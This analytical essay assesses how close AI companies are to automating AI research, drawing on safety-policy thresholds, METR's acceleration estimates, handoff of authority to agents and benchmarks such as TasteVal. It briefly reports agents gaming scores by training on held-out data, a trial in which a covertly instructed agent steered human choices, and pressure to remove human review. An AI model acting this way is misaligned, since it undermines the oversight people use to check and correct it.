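The transition looks slower for AI R&D because it starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 20% of AI R&D by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, so AI would already be speeding up its own development when the economy-wide transition started.

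Davidson described the figures as still in flux, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than the model assumed. With newer data, the model's median date for AI that can do everything moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The share of tasks AI can do is hard to convert into a removal test. At 20%, people still do most of the work, and research would almost certainly stop without them. But AI may fall short of adequacy even at a very high share. Davidson pointed out that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed in 1700, when most people farmed, but with methods that don't help automate the remaining tasks. At 100%, AI can do every research task as well as a professional, which implies adequacy unless research also depends on something essential that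 happens between the tasks. If the company can also afford enough copies of the AI, parity follows.

Davidson's measure concerns what AI *could* readily do. A company might leave such an AI unused for years, and the measure would not change.

### Degrees of autonomy

A share treats each task as either automated or not, although people and AI systems often do a task together. Epoch AI therefore rates each of its sixty-odd research tasks from 0 to 5. Pistillo and colleagues label these automation levels AL0 to AL5:

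- **AL0:** People don't use AI for the task.
- **AL1:** AI is occasionally handy, perhaps for looking something up, but people work as before.
- **AL2:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person drives the work and reviews all of it.
- **AL3:** AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together.
- **AL4:** AI does most of the task after a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
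- **AL5:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic uses the same scale and puts more than 90% of its AI R&D work at AL3 or higher, but says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

An average level is a poor guide to what would happen without people. Suppose AI is at AL5 on fifty-nine of a company's sixty tasks and at AL2 on the other. The average is 4.95, but if research can't continue without that last task, the company hasn't reached adequacy. An average can also make AI look more dependent on people than it is. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. That line might continue without them, and it could be enough for adequacy.

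AL4 is especially ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish supervisors who are hard to do without from those who aren't. One supervisor might approve a hundred results without changing any of them, while another might catch a mistake every month that would have ruined a training run.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and doubts that AI will have to take over every task on the list. Human researchers write memos to tell colleagues about results, for example, but AI systems may share results in other ways. AI might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research. The list would then leave out most of what mattered, and research could pass adequacy while many listed tasks remained at AL0.

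#### The stages researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, which Field and colleagues divide into stages. During "research speedup", AI makes everyone faster but still depends on human oversight. During "collaboration", AI handles parts of a project alone while people still set the overall direction. With "full loop automation", AI runs complete research cycles on its own.

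Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers for interviews, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are better evidence of how such people picture automation than of how it will happen.

Collaboration can fall on either side of parity. Cotra pictures a company that passes the 25% test as one where people set broad goals and thousands of agents do the rest, which is still collaboration. A company whose agents would get stuck within weeks if nobody gave them new goals also counts as collaboration. Full loop automation implies at least adequacy, if the cycles produce something useful. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them, which sounds more like supremacy.

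The acronym ASARA has been used for two different thresholds. In their interviews, Field and colleagues used it for AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a description that today's coding agents already fit. They took the term from earlier work by Daniel Eth, who used it only for AI that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Eth's definition implies research parity or close to it, if the company can run enough copies.

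#### Interns, researchers and successors

OpenAI names its goals after jobs. It said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as a system that could design new kinds of model and make its successors pursue their developers' intentions more reliably.

An intern works on problems that someone else has chosen, which suggests AL3 or AL4. But a laboratory run entirely by interns might eventually discover something, so meeting the intern goal wouldn't show whether research has reached adequacy. An AI that could choose its own questions well would make adequacy very likely. Parity would also depend on how many copies OpenAI could run and how much they sped up its human staff.

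Recursive self-improvement is the nearest equivalent to adequacy. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said in 2026 that it had not yet reached this point. If the successor is better because of new methods, AI alone has made research progress, which is all adequacy requires. The definition sets no minimum speed and doesn't require AI to make the chips, so a system that took ten years to build a successor using chips made by people would qualify.

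### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for when stronger precautions are needed. Several of these thresholds concern the rate of AI progress, because a company can't wait for a removal test but can at least try to measure that rate.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 has a threshold for AI that can either automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers.

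#### Substitution

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at "competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would qualify.

An AI that could do this would keep the company near its full pace without researchers, so *r* would be about 1. Research would have passed parity and the 25% test, but it might not have reached supremacy, since a company that paid $4 billion to replace $1 billion of staff would be better off keeping the staff.

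#### Acceleration

Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities to double. The new rate must be twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so a company moving at double speed would have to do that in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

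It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, is responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic clarified in July that the acceleration condition isn't met if AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out the help from AI, leaving no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

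A company could meet this condition without AI that works alone, for example with AI that doubled its researchers' pace but stopped working when they left. A company whose research ran without people could still miss the condition if new ideas were getting harder to find, though it might meet the threshold through substitution instead.

Anthropic has changed its research threshold several times. In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold in April and July. According to Anthropic, the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". A forecast of when Anthropic will reach it therefore needs to specify which version of the threshold it uses.

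#### What Anthropic reports

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing for a planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

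A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows this because Anthropic can either observe a doubling or expect one.

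The determination is therefore partly a forecast, not a finding that AI could already replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This level measures uplift, so reaching it wouldn't show that AI had reached adequacy. A model reached "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it made a generation's worth of improvement possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and OpenAI could sustain that pace for several months. The fivefold rate is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling, but AI that still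 needed people could also produce it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had separate levels for faster AI progress and for automation. One level applied when AI had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other applied when AI could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The automation level resembles Anthropic's substitution condition but allows much less extra cost.

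### Fast progress with people still indispensable

The evaluator METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, and its findings put the company at quite different points on different scales. According to a summary by Globaia (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. But it concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, and Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life".

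Anthropic was close to its own threshold for speed, but it was still using AI mainly to help people. If AI has doubled the overall pace, research parity requires AI alone to sustain more than half of that pace, which METR's description makes very unlikely. The findings are weaker evidence against adequacy, because many small contributions could still add up to progress, even if it is slow.

METR's figure also comes from well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's overall capabilities, which may not have improved as fast. And METR compared Anthropic with a period when AI may already have been helping somewhat. If so, the speed-up over no AI at all would be larger than the comparison suggests. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so its estimate alone couldn't show whether the rate had doubled.

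### What AI could do and what companies let it do

Most of these milestones concern ability or results. A company also has to decide how much authority to give its AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues follow this decision with the term "handoff", meaning the gradual delegation of AI R&D to AI agents inside a company. They divide it into the following functions:

- *Execution* is the work itself, such as writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the signals that reward a model during training.
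- *Review* means checking the quality of agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour.
- *Decision-making* includes setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model.

Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues require AI to be both able and permitted to perform every function.

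By their account, AI companies have nearly finished handing over execution to agents, and people now review only a tiny selection of what the agents do. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more work, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't specified which ones.

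#### When ability and authority come apart

If an AI could judge as well as any executive whether to begin an expensive training run, but company policy required a person to approve it, handoff would be incomplete even though research at the company might have reached parity or even supremacy. Cotra's tests are based on what would happen without the people, so the approval rule doesn't affect whether the AI meets them.

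A company in a hurry might also give agents more authority than they can use well, for example by letting them approve training runs that they judge badly. Research would look completely automated on the company's organisation chart, but it might become very slow. Pistillo and colleagues would not count this as complete handoff, and if useful research stopped altogether, the company would not have reached adequacy either.

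Keeping humans in charge can make a company reach supremacy sooner. Suppose AI alone would produce 95 units and AI working with people produces 100. If a new rule makes agents wait for human approval, joint output might fall to 90. Removing the people would then raise output to 95, so the company meets the condition for supremacy even though its AI hasn't improved. The rule can still be justified, because it is meant to prevent harm, which the output measure doesn't count.

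If rules require humans to do some steps, Amdahl's formula implies that those steps will take up a larger share of the total time as everything else speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect competition to push companies towards handing the remaining human steps to AI.

People can lose authority without anyone taking it from them, because a company could keep its approval rules while AI makes most of the choices. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is a reason to doubt that people who approve a decision have always made it themselves.

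Complete handoff would also let forecasters measure one of Cotra's missing quantities, the company's research output without humans. Once nobody was directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work, this would be the company's actual output. But forecasters could measure it only after the company had given up control of the process.

### The milestones side by side

The last column of the table gives each milestone's position relative to Cotra's thresholds for AI research, unless it names another sector.

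| Milestone | What it measures | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Which loss would hurt coding more, people or AI | Parity in coding; possibly short of research adequacy |
| Superhuman coder | Coding skill, speed and cost against the best engineer | Past parity in coding; research adequacy likely if taste comes with it |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Research skill against the best humans | From just past parity to the edge of supremacy, depending on the version |
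| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | All cognitive skills against top experts | Past parity; supremacy if cheap enough; production may lack adequacy |
| Davidson's 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI could do | Almost certainly short of adequacy |
| Davidson's 100% of tasks | Share of tasks AI could do | Adequacy, and parity with enough copies |
| AL4 on every task | Human involvement in each task | Undetermined |
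| AL5 on every task | Human involvement in each task | Adequacy likely |
| Full loop automation | Independence over a research cycle | At least adequacy |
| Recursive self-improvement | Ability to develop a successor alone | At least adequacy |
| Anthropic's substitution condition | Ability to replace research staff at up to five times the cost | Past parity; possibly short of supremacy |
| Anthropic's acceleration condition | Rate of AI progress | Undetermined; possibly short of adequacy |
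| OpenAI's "High" level (2025) | Uplift to researchers | Undetermined; possibly short of adequacy |
| Google DeepMind's automation level (2025) | Ability to replace any AI research team at similar cost | Probably past parity |
| Complete handoff | Ability and authority together | At least adequacy |

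## What AI systems now do in AI research without people

Forecasters estimating what an AI company would produce without its people can look at tests in which agents attempt pieces of research without help. A person chose the problem in nearly all of these tests, so the results are better evidence of how well AI carries out research than of whether research would continue if nobody assigned it.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

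For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research often produces results that are hard to judge, and agents probably do worse on such work, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for research as a whole.

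The company's November report counted only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method since September, and it cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Success would have risen even with no improvement in the agents if researchers had learned to avoid giving them unsuitable work, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers had begun to trust agents with harder work. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which is some evidence that they had begun to trust agents with harder work.

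Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. A laboratory without staff would need such code to run its own agents, though it could keep using code that people had already written.

AI systems are also uneven at troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams reported falling attendance at the office hours they held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. One such fault in a training cluster could delay every project that uses the cluster.

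Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, and an agent working on its own has a 46% chance of success at each. If it tries each task once, it completes the project 0.46^5, or 2%, of the time. If it can recognise its failures and try each task up to three times, its chance per task rises to 1 − 0.54^3, or 84%, and it completes 42% of projects. This assumes that each attempt is independent, which is optimistic because an agent that fails to fix a bug once may well fail again. Even so, an agent's ability to tell success from failure could matter as much as its success rate.

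OpenAI defines its automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is probably an important part of that definition, because the company's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October.

### Work that Claude leads at Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work led by AI, as measured by the company, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues give nearly the same figures but date the start of the rise to March. They describe the work as completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. That corresponds to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so people still approve the results.

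Pistillo and colleagues infer from the rise that agents are increasingly making important decisions, such as safety assessments. The 26% figure alone is weak evidence for this, because an agent can lead a debugging job from start to finish without deciding anything about the company's direction.

Anthropic estimates that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Changing the agents' instructions could remove some of these waits, but some of the input presumably contains corrections the agents need.

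Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds at the most open-ended problems its staff give it, where even the person asking isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of these in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

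A session counted as successful if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Claude may be too lenient with its own work. Employees also still decided which problems to give the agent. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% come from different tasks and judges, so they don't show which company's agents are better.

### Agents that run whole projects

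Claude-powered agents designed every experiment in a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those results were 60 and 80, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would have closed half the gap.

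Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working ordinary hours would have worked about 80 hours in that time, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. The result shows that a lot of cheap machine labour can beat a little expert labour, but not that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

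More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, a problem that human researchers face too. People at a company can notice that a method has failed at scale and change the plan, but the project did not test whether agents could do the same.

Agents have also beaten people at improving a small model. PostTrainBench tests how much an AI system can raise the scores of a publicly downloadable model by training it further. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the research system Locus, running on Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 alone. The best score in September 2025 was 9.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

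Given more computing power, Locus produced models that collectively beat Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that human developers had tuned, across the whole set of tests. The comparison probably favours Locus, because its models had to do well only on those tests, while the human developers were making a model for general use. But the benchmark's creators checked the results for cheating, and AI research is meant to produce better training methods.

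Anthropic tests each new Claude model on an even narrower goal, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the test covers only the part of research that comes after someone has decided what to optimise.

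### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

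Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a fair comparison with people, because it used only moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. Suppose researchers choose well 90% of the time and a model only 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the test includes only the researchers' mistakes, the model wins 70% of the comparisons even though it is the worse judge overall.

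The selection of cases matters less for the rise from 51% to 64%, since every model faced the same ones. With 129 cases, though, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The test also covered only single steps, whereas in a project an agent ran alone, each choice would affect the steps that followed.

#### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this selection problem by giving people and models the same research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and training language models, and kept the details secret so that no model could have learned the answers. The person or model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to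 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They measured research taste by how much computing a model saved, so a model that needed 20 chip-hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40 would have a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

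The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and the models did far better on some than on others. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, a doubling of the best models' multiplier every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mostly in reaching a good answer sooner. Speed matters a great deal for parity, but adequacy has no minimum speed, so the trend in final scores is more relevant to it.

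Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the human submissions, contained a structural component missing from the published literature. Of the human submissions, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish the models from experts given the same 40 hours of chip time.

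The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. If agents at an unstaffed laboratory also skipped this check, they could spend months building on results that were noise.

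Researchers often have no ready-made score to work towards, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores. The models built their own tests to replace the missing score in almost every attempt, and they could still make progress, though more slowly.

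#### Choosing a research question

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers published in 2026 in the same four areas of computer science. The agents wrote their proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They fell well short of the human researchers' taste, and were better at finding the directions that people later pursued than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

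Agents score better by this standard when they agree with people. An original idea that would have worked could count against an agent if nobody published on it in 2026. The result is therefore better evidence that agents choose differently from researchers than that they choose badly.

Agents can beat experts at designing experiments in TasteVal but still have trouble proposing concrete approaches in *IdeaTaste*. One likely reason is that a model in TasteVal learns from each experiment before designing the next, whereas the agents in *IdeaTaste* had to propose an approach without trying anything first.

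### Time horizons and what they leave out

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons, which are based on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

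METR needed longer tasks because the best models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for such uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

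Even with perfect timings, equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving at a steady rate.

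The largest uncertainty in measuring time horizons is which tasks to count. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* puts horizons on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check at about 20 times those on METR's tasks. Horizons on real research tasks are shorter than those on METR's. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably no more than a few hours.

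*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Some of this gap may come from how OpenAI counts success, since a researcher might interrupt an agent that would have finished the job. But a factor of 33 is hard to explain by interruptions alone, and real work has fewer clear instructions and automatic checks than METR's tasks.

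Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. This result may be more informative about an unstaffed laboratory than another doubling of the time horizon, because researchers need new evaluations once their models have mastered the old ones.

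### Has AI research reached adequacy?

AI research could reach adequacy through a single line of work that kept producing better methods, however slowly. The best argument that it already has is that some research goals can be pursued indefinitely. For example, agents could keep looking for ways to train an equally good model with less computing power, without needing a new assignment each time they found one. Recent models are also less likely to stall. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of their 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

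Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, are years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude does well.

Opponents can reply that small improvements eventually run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples of deeper ideas that people contributed to a contest to train a small language model quickly. One of them, Muon, a method for adjusting a network during training, cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Without ideas like this, a laboratory with no staff might progress for a while and then stop. Nobody knows how soon it would stop, and agents might have such ideas if they worked for much longer than TasteVal allows.

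A permanent goal also needs a reliable measure of success. Agents can raise a score without improving anything, and in TasteVal the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. Jaffe and Sherburn checked final submissions from current frontier models and found that none broke the rules, but people had designed the tasks to make cheating difficult. In a laboratory without people, agents would have to notice when a score had stopped being useful and design a better one. METR's results suggest that they are still bad at this.

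The frequent human interventions at OpenAI are harder to interpret. Some probably corrected errors that would have ruined the work. Others may only have told the agent what a particular researcher wanted, which would be unnecessary if there were no researchers to satisfy. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long agents can keep making progress without people. TasteVal attempts last at most five days, which is too short to test Cotra's guess that agents would get stuck within weeks. The agents in Anthropic's project worked for 800 hours in total, but in parallel, so the project took much less calendar time.

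On the literal definition, AI research has probably reached adequacy, at least for small models. Agents have found better training methods for these models, and they can make some progress without a score to guide them. It is much less clear that they could keep improving frontier models, because in the best example of agents running a whole project, the result didn't transfer cleanly to frontier scale.

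A company could investigate this while its human researchers continue their usual work. It could give agents their own computing cluster and one broad goal, let them work for six months without human contact, and then have researchers test the resulting methods on a large model. Anthropic's project used only $18,000 of computing power, so a trial with small models could run much longer and still be cheap for a leading AI company, though testing the methods at full scale would cost far more.

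## How much AI systems speed up AI research today

Whether AI research has reached parity depends partly on how much slower it would be without AI. Published figures for AI's effect range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, largely because they measure different things.

### Three kinds of uplift

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up the writing of software. If a job that used to take a developer six hours takes two with AI, the coding uplift on that job is 3.

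*Research-labour uplift* covers everything a researcher does, including reading, planning and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests this definition. Suppose Anthropic's technical staff lost all their AI tools but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. If Anthropic would be indifferent between that and its present situation, the research-labour uplift is 4. Hiring four times as many people would help less because a team of ten, as Cotra points out, doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

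The *speed-up of overall progress* is how many times faster a company's models improve with AI's help. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so this factor is usually smaller than the research-labour uplift. Converting one kind of uplift into another requires a model of how research works. Staff could feel four times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast, and both figures could be correct.

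### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

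METR took no payment. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees first had access to them, which let it include models that Anthropic never released.

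METR found that scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR's overall judgement uses a slightly different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks.

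The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The available scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the 1.4 estimate is a good reason to take the lower end of METR's range seriously.

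Newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible, because their scores don't fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for such a jump. Including the latest of these internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models, to 1.9.

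The benchmarks could bias the estimate in either direction. Models score near the maximum on many of them, which can hide further improvement. But AI companies can train models much more easily on tasks that a computer can grade than on vaguely defined work, so progress on messy real-world tasks may have accelerated less than progress on the benchmarks.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled relied on more than AECI, but most of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR couldn't publish several intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that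 the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

METR's judgement is more credible than a company's unsupported statement about itself, because METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions mattered to those conclusions. Still, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team wasn't unanimous. An outsider who distrusts METR's judgement has only the public analysis of AECI, which is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near-tripling.

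#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of all progress. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, the company would make 1.2 units a year, so AI has multiplied its pace by about 1.7.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more ideas.

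Devoting a larger share of computing power to experiments could also have sped up research, even if training compute grew no faster than before. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, which might have helped test this explanation. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

Progress can also speed up because of a new kind of model, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models probably explain only part of METR's finding, because developers released the first ones in 2024 and METR's baseline already includes some of the progress they brought.

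### Anthropic's own estimates of overall progress

In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration of its progress as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a higher estimate, that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

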